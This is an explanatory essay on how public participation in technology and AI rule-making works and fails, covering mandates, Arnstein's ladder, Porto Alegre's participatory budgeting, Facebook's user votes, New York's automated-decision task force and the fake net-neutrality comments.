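# Public participation in setting technology rules: how it fails and what AI policy processes can learn

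## What public participation in technology rules is, and the steps it goes through

Public participation means letting people who hold no office in an organisation help shape its decisions. Governments have long used it for budgets, town planning and environmental regulation. They now also use it for technology rules, such as what an online service must disclose or how a public agency may use AI. Since 2023, AI companies have also asked members of the public how language models, the programs behind chatbots, should behave.

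Every such process has a sponsor, the government body or company that pays for it and can change the rules. A convener recruits the participants, briefs them, moderates their discussions and reports the outcome. Sometimes the sponsor and convener are the same organisation. The mandate consists of the question the sponsor asks participants, the limits on what they may recommend, and the sponsor's promise about what it will do with their answer.

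### Four kinds of process

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget, usually once a year. The practice began in Brazil in 1989, and the City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, says more than 7,500 cities now use it. The Participatory Budgeting Project's *What Is Participatory Budgeting?* (2022) describes the usual steps: a steering committee writes the rules, residents suggest ideas, volunteers develop the ideas into proposals, residents vote, and the government funds the winning projects. Cambridge is partway through a $500,000 cycle. It took ideas until 11 October 2026, volunteers are now researching them, and residents aged 12 or over can vote for up to five projects in March 2027. In the previous cycle, more than 70 volunteers narrowed over 1,100 ideas to 20 proposals. City staff must approve every proposal before it goes on the ballot.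 Boston, which runs a similar cycle, excludes some ideas from the start. The City of Boston's *Participatory Budgeting* (2026) gives examples that include paying a public employee's salary, running trains more often, and surveillance that would disproportionately harm residents.

An open online consultation is simpler. The sponsor publishes a draft or a list of questions, and anyone may respond before the deadline. Under the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for Commission staff, a public consultation normally runs for 12 weeks. Staff must publish a short factual summary within about eight weeks of the close, and later a fuller report on how far the responses affected the result. They do not have to reply to individual respondents. The manual also warns that respondents are self-selected and are not a statistical sample of the EU population. Consultations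 on narrower documents can be faster. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) announced a 26-day comment period, from 8 May to 3 June, on draft guidance about when companies must tell users they are dealing with AI. The final guidance was out by 23 July, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), a notice from a technology-law society.

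A deliberative poll measures how opinions change when people have time to learn about an issue. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988. A random sample first answers a survey. The organisers then invite the respondents to a weekend event, send them balanced briefing material, and divide them into small groups with trained moderators. The groups draw up questions for competing experts and politicians, and then everyone answers the original survey again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and presents the shift in answers as the conclusion the whole public would reach if it were better informed. The reliability of that inference depends on how well the people who attend represent the public and how balanced the briefing is. A deliberative poll is one form of mini-public, a small group that resembles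 the population, learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a judgment. Other forms, such as citizens' assemblies, end in written recommendations. Many conveners choose the members by sortition, a lottery that usually has quotas for traits such as age, sex and region.

Public-input exercises on model behaviour are the newest of the four. The convener recruits people online, often with quotas, and asks them to vote on short statements about what an AI system should do, or to compare several of a model's answers to the same request. Participants can usually add statements or explain their choices. The convener looks for views with broad support, and the company turns these into rules or checks them against its existing rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements, and Anthropic trained an experimental model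 on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked a similar number of people from several countries to compare answers, as part of work it calls collective alignment. Neither exercise gave participants a binding vote.

### How a written rule reaches a language model

Applying a rule to a language model takes more work than adding a winning proposal to a city's budget, because nobody programs the model's answers line by line. During training, the model learned to produce text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and the developer has to adjust them further until the answers fit the rule.

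The starting point is a written document. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A common way of training on such a document goes as follows:

1. Staff assemble requests to which a rule applies, and the model writes two or more answers to each.
2. A judge picks the answer that fits the rule better. The judge may be a person with written guidelines or another AI model with the rule in front of it.
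3. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce answers with higher scores.

The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, judges are equally likely to pick either one. They pick an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95% of the time. The scores therefore reduce disagreement among judges to a gap between two numbers. If judges split 60 to 40, the majority's answer gets a slightly higher score, and further training can lead the model to give that answer nearly every time.

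Developers combine this with other methods. In Anthropic's original constitutional training, the model also criticised and rewrote its own answers against a principle, then learned from the rewritten versions. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about the text of the rules before it answers. With any of these methods, the wording of a rule affects the model only through the examples and judgments that people or models derive from it. If the judges read "be careful about legal questions" as "refuse legal questions", the model will learn to refuse them.

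OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for people. The company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully match the text. Training can lag behind a new version, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the text, public feedback is one of several inputs, and staff from various departments approve the final wording.

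An organisation that buys access to a model usually writes instructions for it rather than training it. The organisation's software places these instructions before each conversation, and the developer's firmest rules override them. A city would normally set rules for its own chatbot this way.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for participation measures how much power the public has. Arnstein (1969) set out its eight levels in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drawing on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of them, Model Cities. She defined participation as a redistribution of power to people excluded from politics and the economy.

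| Rung | Band | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials put residents on committees that rubber-stamp plans |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem to cure |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials explain plans and offer no channel for a reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions and give no assurance of acting on them |
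| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, perhaps from a few board seats, and officials decide |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents have the dominant say over a plan or programme |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern the programme and its management |

Arnstein gave real examples of the upper rungs. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation obtained five of 11 seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council, which she counted as partnership. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation held 11 of 21 seats, which she counted as delegated power. She acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

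The ladder is still a good way to find out who decides, but it is a poor measure of a process's quality because it ranks power and leaves out the quality of the input and its effects. Of the four kinds of process, participatory budgeting reaches the upper rungs, at least for the projects on the ballot. The other three count as consultation whenever the sponsor keeps the final decision, so a random sample of people who spent a weekend questioning experts is on the same rung as a web form full of copied messages.

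Arnstein's own evidence shows why the difference matters, because it includes a problem that more power would not have fixed. Many surveys reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their other options. Arnstein suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, calls the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool, partly because it mixes describing the public's influence with approving of it. For some decisions, a consultative role suits the public better than full control. Tritter and McCallum (2006), writing about health care in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, object that a scale of power ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring,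 and that taking part can be a goal in itself. Fung replaces the ladder with three questions: who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how their conclusions connect to public action. For AI rules, the third question needs to be split, because a sponsor can adopt a recommendation in writing and still run a system that does not follow it.

### From mandate to revision

Public participation takes eight steps to get from a sponsor's question to a lasting change in a system. In a hypothetical example, a city plans to put a chatbot on its benefits website and hires a non-profit to ask residents what rules the chatbot should follow.

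1. Mandate. The city asks what the chatbot should do when it is unsure whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Residents may recommend anything lawful, except dropping the chatbot. The city promises a written response to each recommendation.
2. Recruitment. The non-profit draws 60 residents by lottery and reserves places for people who claim benefits.
3. Deliberation. Over two weekends the residents hear from claimants, caseworkers and engineers, and try out a prototype.
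4. Aggregation, the procedure that turns many differing judgments into one result. The residents vote on statements, and those with at least 70% support go forward. One reads: "Offer a caseworker before telling anyone that they do not qualify."
5. Written rule. The city's lawyers change this to "The assistant may refer users to a caseworker where appropriate."
6. System behaviour. A contractor adds the sentence to the chatbot's instructions. In tests, the chatbot seldom offers a caseworker.
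7. Public claim. The mayor announces that residents wrote the chatbot's rules.
8. Revision. A year later the contractor switches to a new model and rewrites the instructions. Nobody asks the 60 residents.

The limit in the first step is large. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for points in the development of an AI system where public preferences could enter. The earliest is the decision whether to build the system at all.

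Losses along such a chain multiply. If half of what residents contributed survives each of four steps, say recruitment, aggregation, drafting and building the system, about 6% reaches the chatbot (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). The total can never exceed the share that survives the worst step, because no step can pass on more than it receives. If three steps each preserve 90% and the fourth preserves 10%, about 7% gets through. Perfecting the three good steps would raise this only to 10%, while improving the bad one to 50% would raise it to 36%. A convener with a fixed budget should therefore find the weakest step before spending more on, for example, a larger sample. These figures are a simplification, because input does not come in equal units. The calculation also applies only to input that should survive, since some of it, such as duplicates and unlawful proposals, ought to drop out.

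One of two common failures is participant capture, in which an organised, self-selected, fake or sponsor-dependent set of participants controls a process's input. If the city had used an open web form, the chatbot's supplier could have asked its employees to fill it in, or someone could have written a script to submit hundreds of invented comments. A panel hand-picked from charities that depend on city grants would be captured by the city. Fung notes that people with a special interest can also pack open meetings. Organised groups are entitled to argue their case, and a claimants' union may know more about benefits than 60 residents drawn by lottery. The problem arises when the sponsor reports one group's view as the view of the city's residents.

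Legitimacy-washing means using a consultation to justify a decision that the participants could not have changed. The city would be doing this if it had approved the chatbot's rules before the first weekend. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven held by officials who had already drafted a grant proposal. They asked some 300 residents for a show of hands on each component, starting with whether they favoured a health clinic, and presented the meeting as participation in planning. A sponsor is not legitimacy-washing if it hears a recommendation it could adopt and rejects it with reasons, even if the refusal is unwelcome.

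These cases differ in uptake, the degree to which the sponsor's written rules change because of participants' input. Suppose the residents make ten recommendations. The city's draft already contained four of them, and the city adds three and rejects three. An official could truthfully announce that seven of the ten are in the rules, but uptake is three at most, and lower if the lawyers would have added one of those three anyway. Nobody outside the city government can determine uptake without a dated copy of the draft from before the process began.

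### The case for participation and the case against it

One reason to involve the public is that people know things officials and engineers do not. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and were often the only people nearby who would. According to Arnstein, the two sides then dropped the education programme in favour of new credit institutions.

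Fairness is a separate argument for participation, and it would hold even if the public had nothing to teach the experts. *Public Deliberation In Age Of Direct Citizen Participation* (Roberts, 2004) describes it as a right to take part in decisions that affect one's life. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a small number of people make many of the important choices in AI. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest, arguing that whoever sets the aims of very powerful systems is in effect choosing humanity's future, and that humanity should therefore make that choice. It leaves open how to combine billions of conflicting wishes into one aim.

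Sponsors often care most about acceptance. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a review of research on environmental decisions, describes an experiment in which Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Some read that experts had made the decisions, while others read that the public had contributed equally. The second group supported the outcome significantly more, though both groups ranked the risks similarly. The result supports participation, but it also explains the appeal of legitimacy-washing, since just reading that the public was involved raised people's support.

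The National Academies reviewed the literature and found that participation is, on average, associated with better decisions and more legitimacy, but that some processes make matters worse. Much depends on the format. In one set of 239 cases, researchers rated fewer than a quarter of the processes built on public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations. They added that negotiations and mediations, the more intensive formats, sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or avoiding issues. In a later article, Fung judged that the effect on legitimacy was still unclear and that social justice was the hardest goal to achieve.

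The first objections to public participation concern expertise and cost. Irvin and Stansbury (2004) wrote *Citizen Participation in Decision Making* after an unsuccessful attempt to involve the public in managing a river basin. They observe that one competent administrator might need only a month, a day or an hour to reach the same decision as a citizens' group, and that money for meetings can come out of the budget for the work itself. Many people would also rather pay someone else to decide. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of people phoned for details of a participatory process, although members of the public had said they meant to take part. People who do attend tend to have strong views or time to spare.

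Slow consultation is a particular problem for AI rules. If a consultation runs for 12 weeks and its summary is published eight weeks later, the process takes 20 weeks. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it usually wrote the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so a consultation on a detailed rule could report after the rule had changed. Questions about values, such as when a model should defer to its user, stay relevant for longer.

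The remaining objection is that voters already have representatives. In American City & County's *By the people, for the people*, Menser, a supporter of participatory budgeting, says the first complaint he hears is that spending public money is the job of elected officials. He replies that officials do better when they work with voters on policy than when they decide alone. Arnstein records a sharper exchange, in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils represent the community. Adam Walinsky cited Bedford-Stuyvesant in reply, a New York district of 450,000 people that got its first member of Congress only in 1968, after a lawsuit.

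The objection is a serious one for a city's process, because residents can vote out a council but not a 60-member panel. Voters do not elect an AI company, but their elected government could regulate it, and a company that has consulted the public may cite that consultation as a reason not to be regulated.

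## Deciding what the public may decide

A sponsor makes its most important choices when it writes the mandate, before it recruits anyone. Even a perfectly representative panel cannot change a rule that the sponsor has kept out of the mandate. The sponsor also decides then whether the panel's conclusions will bind it, oblige it to respond, or only inform it.

### Whether "do not build it" is an allowed answer

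The city in the benefits example did not let residents recommend dropping the chatbot. If it had asked how people could get help with their claims faster, residents might have chosen more caseworkers or a shorter form. Broad questions give participants more power, but the answers are harder to turn into rules and may cost more than the sponsor has. If the city had asked only how the chatbot should word a refusal, it could have acted on the answer within a week, but residents would have decided very little.

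Bachmann and colleagues start with the decision whether to build at all, and they accept that the best solution to a problem may involve no technology. Governments often skip this decision. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many state leaders plan how to use AI before they have decided whether to use it. They cite a survey in which 59% of state and local government employees said that their agency had made an AI application available by 2024. Refusing a system gets harder with time. Once an agency has signed a contract and moved its phone staff to other work, a panel that recommends dropping the system is asking for a second reorganisation, so the question of whether to use AI should come before procurement.

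A sponsor can have good reasons not to let participants reject a system. For instance, an elected council may already have voted for it. The sponsor should then tell participants at the start that they cannot reject the system, and avoid describing the result as public approval. An AI company is unlikely to let a panel cancel its main product, but it can ask the panel whether a model should offer a particular service at all, such as companionship for teenagers.

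Who writes the mandate also matters. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people should decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Taken literally, this would require an endless series of decisions, because somebody has to set the terms for that council too. A sponsor can get part of the benefit by publishing a draft mandate for comment, or by letting participants propose changes to the question at their first meeting.

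### Porto Alegre: real authority that a mayor could withdraw

Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil that then had about 1.2 million people, began participatory budgeting in 1989 under a mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party. The party wanted to move public money towards poorer districts and to win voters there. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes the yearly cycle that other Brazilian cities copied with variations:

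1. Officials held neighbourhood assemblies open to every resident and reported on the works approved in earlier years. Residents listed the investments they wanted and elected representatives.
2. Some of these representatives, called delegates, met across the city and drew up a list of priorities for each region.
3. Others, called councillors, sat with officials on a participatory council. It set the criteria for dividing the money, which combined residents' rankings with population, poverty and the local shortage of the service. The mayor's team and the council then agreed on the investments.
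4. The city's legislature voted on the budget.
5. Delegates and councillors checked the works and reported faults or delays to the mayor.

Residents had no say over salaries or debt repayments. They worked on public services and investment, which made up close to half of the budget in a financially healthy municipality. Their authority was political and had little legal force, because Brazilian budgets are indicative and a mayor may leave a listed project unbuilt. The process added a public record of promises and people to check it.

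Fewer than 1,000 people took part in each of the first two years. Attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992, after the city had started to build what participants asked for, and exceeded 20,000 a year by the late 1990s. Women, older people, people on low incomes and supporters of the Workers' Party made up a larger share of the assemblies than of the city's population. The councillors tended to have more education or income than the average resident.

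To find out whether the practice changed anything, Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas of Brazil from 1990 to 2004, 228 of which used it at some point. The main equation is

y(i,t) = a(i) + c(t) + b·PB(i,t) + d·X(i,t) + e(i,t).

Here y is the outcome in area i and year t, such as the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation. PB is normally 1 in years with participatory budgeting and 0 in years without. The term a(i) accounts for permanent differences between areas, c(t) accounts for nationwide changes in each year, X covers the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends in each state, and e is the remaining error. The number of interest is b, the average difference in y associated with adopting participatory budgeting.

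The estimated effect on health and sanitation spending was 3.3 percentage points of the whole budget (b = 0.033), compared with the country's average share of 11% in 1990. Across all her tests, Gonçalves puts the effect at two to three points. Adopting areas did not spend more in total, but they spent smaller shares on housing, administration and education. This roughly matches the priorities of the assemblies, which kept ranking sewers and drains near the top of their lists. Infant mortality fell by one to two deaths per 1,000 infants, or 5–10% of its 1990 level.

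*Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) examines participatory budgeting in the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. It compares about 1,100 pairs of observations, each matching a city that had participatory budgeting with one that lacked it but was similar in size, wealth, politics and region. Cities with participatory budgeting spent 6% more per person on health and sanitation and had 11% lower infant mortality. The differences grew with time. Cities in their first four years of participatory budgeting did not spend significantly more than cities that had never tried it, but those with eight or more years of it spent 23% more. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, which covered only 1991 to 2000, found small reductions in the worst poverty and no dramatic improvement.

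These figures could include the effects of other things reforming mayors did at the same time, such as reorganising clinics, because cities were not randomly assigned to use participatory budgeting. Controlling for the mayor's party helps, but it doesn't account for differences between energetic and idle mayors in the same party. The growth over time is also harder to interpret because cities with more money to invest kept the practice for longer. Gonçalves's data record only whether a municipality used participatory budgeting, so they cannot show how much the results depended on the amount of money residents controlled. Still, two studies with different methods found that money moved towards the services residents had asked for and that fewer infants died.

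In 2004 the Workers' Party lost the mayoralty of Porto Alegre to José Fogaça. The assemblies continued, but Simon Langelier, a doctoral student studying the process, estimated in an article carried by CETRI, a Belgian research centre, that the city had carried out only 10% of residents' demands in 2006. At one assembly in 2008, officials did not give their usual report on what the city had and had not built the previous year. The city suspended the process in 2017, according to the World Resources Institute's *Porto Alegre*. Brazilian mayors can start participatory budgeting without the legislature's approval, which helped it spread quickly but also made it easy for later mayors to neglect it.

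Other Brazilian cities also gave up participatory budgeting, under mayors of every party. The number using it peaked at 137 in 2004, according to *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, a statistical study of all the country's municipalities from 1996 to 2016. The study attributes much of the decline to national fiscal laws that limited local deficits and reserved money for health and education. Municipal investment, the main thing residents could decide on, fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave a street on time, but larger works ran past the end of a mayor's term, and residents lost interest when the process did not produce results. A mandate can therefore shrink while its wording stays the same. An AI company could do something similar by keeping a public panel on its published rules while moving important decisions into internal guidelines.

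### Why copies often control so little money

Cities abroad could copy the assemblies and the ballot far more easily than the political conditions behind them. The Workers' Party had come to power promising to change who got public money, and Brazilian mayors had the freedom to act on that promise. As the World Bank and other international bodies took up participatory budgeting, it lost its link with the left and became a technique any government could adopt. A government content with its existing priorities has little reason to open its main budget to the public. It can instead set aside a fixed sum that it can announce in advance and afford to lose.

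Practical limits also favor small funds and projects. Payroll, debt and services required by law take up most of a city's money. A yearly vote suits small one-off projects better than a sewage system that takes six years to build. A fund like Cambridge's $500,000 fits within these limits.

The size of the fund matters when a sponsor cites Brazil as evidence. Gonçalves found a shift of about three percentage points of the whole budget. Residents who control 0.5% of a budget can directly shift at most 0.5%, even if they spend it all on clinics. A small fund may still pay for useful things and help people learn how the city works, but nobody should expect it to reduce infant mortality. *Participatory budgeting and well-being*, a worldwide review by Touchton, McNulty and Wampler (2024), found very few rigorous comparative studies and concluded that the benefits depend on favourable design, rules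 and local conditions.

### Facebook's votes: a binding rule that users could not trigger

Unlike Porto Alegre's residents, Facebook's users had a written rule under which their vote could bind the sponsor. The company introduced voting in 2009, after an uproar over changes it had made to its terms of service without asking anyone. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) explains the rule's two thresholds. More than 7,000 comments on a proposed change triggered a vote, which was binding if more than 30% of all active registered users took part and advisory otherwise.

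| Vote | Users (approx.) | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | About 600,000 | 0.3% | About 75% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old ones |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old ones |

Facebook adopted its new documents after all three votes. In 2009, when voters agreed with the company, it said it would ignore the turnout threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Kobie's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company's general counsel also said it would lower the threshold. The threshold was still 30% in 2012, and the company applied it when voters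 disagreed with its proposals. The changes adopted that December abolished the votes.

Users probably could not have met the condition. Reaching 300 million votes in the seven days of December voting would have taken about 450 times the actual turnout. At the 2009 turnout of 0.3%, a billion users would have cast three million votes, 1% of the number required. Porto Alegre would have failed the same test in its best years, because it would have needed 360,000 people, 30% of its 1.2 million residents, and a little over 20,000 came.

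As the number of users grew, the number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000, while the number of votes needed to bind the company rose from 60 million to 300 million. Users could therefore force a vote more easily, but the result was less likely to be binding.

A turnout threshold also rewards people for not voting. Suppose 250 million users had voted against the December changes and 40 million for them. The total of 290 million would have fallen short of the threshold, leaving Facebook free to make the changes. If another 15 million supporters of the changes had voted, the total would have reached 305 million and the rejection would have become binding.

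Facebook's defence has some merit. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Elliot Schrage, its vice president for communications and public policy, pointed out that less than 1% of users had voted despite emails and notices in their news feeds. A self-selected group that small may not represent a billion people. He had argued earlier, in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), that letting the number of comments trigger a vote encouraged quantity over quality, and that regulators now held the company to account. The company said that users' written comments led to changes, including new wording on sharing data with affiliated companies. The vote was a poor way to express an opinion, because users could only choose between two long documents that the company had written. The Los Angeles Times reported that it took about an hour to work out how the two documents in the 2009 vote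 differed.

If low turnout was the worry, the company could have polled a random sample of users. If it had invited 2,000 people and all of them had replied, the result would have been accurate to within about two percentage points, whether the site had 200 million users or a billion.

### New York's task force: advice without information

An advisory mandate can be useful if the advisers know what they are advising on. New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 set up a task force on automated decision systems, the software that agencies use to make decisions about residents or help staff make them. The original bill would have made agencies publish source code, but the council replaced this requirement with the task force, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). The mayor appointed officials and outside experts in May 2018. Under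 the law, they were to recommend procedures to explain decisions, detect and remedy discrimination, inform the public and archive old systems. Their mandate did not include deciding whether agencies should be using any particular system.

Nearly a year later, two of the experts told the city council that the work was failing. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) said that the city had not identified a single system to the members despite numerous requests. Officials had cited privacy and security, but the day before the hearing they suggested that two examples might follow at some point. The members had also started designing a standard form for agencies to describe each system, but the city had them abandon it. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give members a legal right to request information.

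A city spokesperson defended the process in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, saying that the group had reviewed specific examples and reached overwhelming consensus on the main recommendations. The final report, by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), confirms that members eventually reviewed four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. This is compatible with the members' public complaints, because they saw the examples after complaining and could learn little from four systems about what the rest of the city's agencies were using.

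The law allowed this. Under its terms, the city did not have to follow the recommendations, or to disclose information if disclosure would be illegal, interfere with police work, endanger public safety or reveal proprietary information. Each exemption is reasonable for some documents, but together they covered almost anything an agency might want to keep private, and no independent person could check whether they applied.

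The definition of an automated decision system caused more trouble because it was broad enough to include a spreadsheet formula. After months of discussion, the members had not agreed on a better one. They also disagreed about whether a new city office should have enforcement powers. The final proposals were general because the group recommended only what it could agree on, and city officials held all three chairs and several seats. These included a central office, guidelines and public education, often qualified by the phrase "where legally permissible". Meredith Whittaker, a former member, said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the report could have been written without a task force. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that the oversight function the city then set up exempted the police's investigative tools.

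### Would a binding vote be reckless?

Many officials and engineers would call it reckless to let the public make binding technical rules, and for some rules they would be right. Residents might vote that the benefits chatbot must never make a mistake about eligibility, which no contractor can deliver. They might require the city to publish details that would help fraudsters. A rule can also go out of date when the contractor changes the model. If a rule breaks the law, the residents who voted for it won't have to defend it in court.

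The objection is much weaker when people choose among options that would all work. In Porto Alegre, residents set priorities, and proposals were also assessed for technical and financial feasibility. People with little formal education directed money to sewers, and there was no sign that this harmed public health. Sewers are easier to judge than software, because residents can see whether a street floods. But choosing between a chatbot that answers faster and one that refers more cases to a person is also a choice about priorities, and people can make it without knowing how to train a model. The sponsor can commit to following the public's choice and let engineers decide how to implement it.

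Someone still has to decide which options are workable, and officials can use that step to quietly remove options they dislike. Gonçalves argues from Brazilian case studies that the criteria should be transparent and open to public debate, so that "technical" analysis does not distort what people asked for. The sponsor could publish its reason for excluding an option before the vote and give participants time to revise the option. An expiry date and a narrow emergency clause would deal with most of the remaining risk from binding rules. If a rule created a security hole, for example, the city could suspend it for 30 days and publish the reason.

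There are also several options between a binding vote and plain advice.

| Mandate | What the sponsor must do | What the sponsor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | Put the result into effect | The question and the options |
| Veto | Drop any proposal that participants reject | The drafting of proposals |
| Guaranteed legislative vote | Send the recommendation to elected members by a set date | Its own advice to those members |
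| Comply or explain | Adopt each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing | The judgment of whether its reasons are good enough |
| Advisory | Receive the result | The whole decision |

A veto is safer than a power to write rules, because participants cannot impose anything unworkable, but it gives them less influence than it seems to. Suppose the chatbot now offers a caseworker in 20% of doubtful cases and residents would like 60%. If they can only accept or reject the city's proposal, and they prefer whichever option is closer to 60%, they will accept 25%, because rejecting it leaves them with 20%. The city can then report that residents approved. Participants do better with a veto if they can also propose amendments, or if rejection stops the system from launching.

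A guaranteed vote by the legislature addresses the complaint that unelected participants are replacing elected representatives. Porto Alegre's budget went to the city's legislature every year, and councillors could find it awkward to reject a plan that thousands of residents had helped write. Similarly, a citizens' commission in Oakland, California, advises the city council before it votes on surveillance technology. The deadline matters because a recommendation can otherwise sit in a committee indefinitely. A company has no legislature, but its board could vote and publish the result.

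Comply or explain suits detailed AI rules, which change quickly and often raise problems that participants could not foresee. The sponsor keeps the final say but must publicly explain why it rejects a recommendation. It could still avoid a proper explanation by answering 40 recommendations with one paragraph about safety and cost, or by relying on exemptions as wide as New York's. To prevent this, the mandate can require the sponsor to answer each recommendation separately, by a deadline, and in enough detail for an outsider to check the reason. If the city says that offering a caseworker in every doubtful case would cost too much, it should publish the estimate.

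A sponsor can also mix these powers. The city might commit to using whichever of three tested versions of the chatbot residents choose, follow their recommendations on the wording of its answers or explain why it didn't, and treat their views on the choice of contractor as advice. It would have to tell residents which power they had on each question, so that they didn't think they were deciding a matter on which they were only advising.

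### Questions to settle in writing before recruitment

The sponsor should answer these in a dated public document, and the convener should refuse to start recruiting without it.

1. What exactly is the question, and which decisions has the sponsor already made?
2. May participants recommend that the sponsor not build the system, delay it or switch it off? If not, who decided that it should go ahead, and when?
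3. Which other answers are out of bounds, and for what reason? Who rules on a borderline proposal, and can participants appeal?
4. For each part of the question, is the result binding, a veto, a recommendation that goes to a vote, a recommendation that the sponsor must adopt or answer, or advice?
5. If there is a threshold for turnout or support, how many people is that in absolute numbers, and has any comparable process ever reached it?
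6. How much money, or which named rules and systems, does the result control? What share is that of everything the sponsor decides in this area?
7. Which documents, systems and test results may participants see, and by what date? Who outside the sponsor checks a refusal?
8. Do participants decide by majority or by consensus, and may a minority publish its own view?
9. By what date will the sponsor act or reply, and who signs the reply?
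10. Who can change or end this mandate, how much notice must they give, and what happens to recommendations that the sponsor has accepted but not yet carried out?

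## Recruiting participants and preventing capture

After a sponsor publishes its mandate, the convener has to recruit participants to answer the question. Anyone who can choose those participants, or pose as them, can shift the result without persuading anyone.

### Five routes to capture

A convener has to watch for five routes to capture: participants who are self-selected, organised, fake or dependent on a sponsor, and professionals who answer on behalf of others. For example, charity staff might answer a city's questions about its benefits chatbot for claimants who have never seen the questions. Each route leaves different traces in the data.

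| Route | Sign in the data | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Respondents differ from the census in age, district or education | The rule mainly concerns the groups that replied | Put the same question to a random sample |
| Organised interests | Bursts of replies within hours, with shared sentences | Real people used a template they agree with | Ask who ran the campaign, and count distinct arguments |
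| Professional proxies | Job titles and office addresses where the convener expected affected people | Affected people chose the organisation to speak for them | Ask how it consulted them, and compare their own answers |
| Fake participants | Repeated or stolen identities, evenly timed replies | Several people share an address or a computer | Contact a random sample of the named people |
| Dependence on the sponsor | Grantees and employees back the sponsor's draft far more than others do | They know the subject better | Publish financial ties, and compare secret votes with open ones |

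The convener should delete only the fake replies, since the others come from real people whose arguments the city can still use.

### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

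Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and the main cable and telecom associations, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million against it, many of which had postal addresses outside the United States. With about 8.5 million fakes for repeal and 9.3 million against, most of the comments in a simple count would have been fake.

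The industry campaign hired lead-generation firms, which collect and sell people's contact details. One was supposed to place online advertisements and ask people for permission to comment in their names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that the firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, but had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online. It took most of the others from records it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. Two other companies were between this firm and Broadband for America. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

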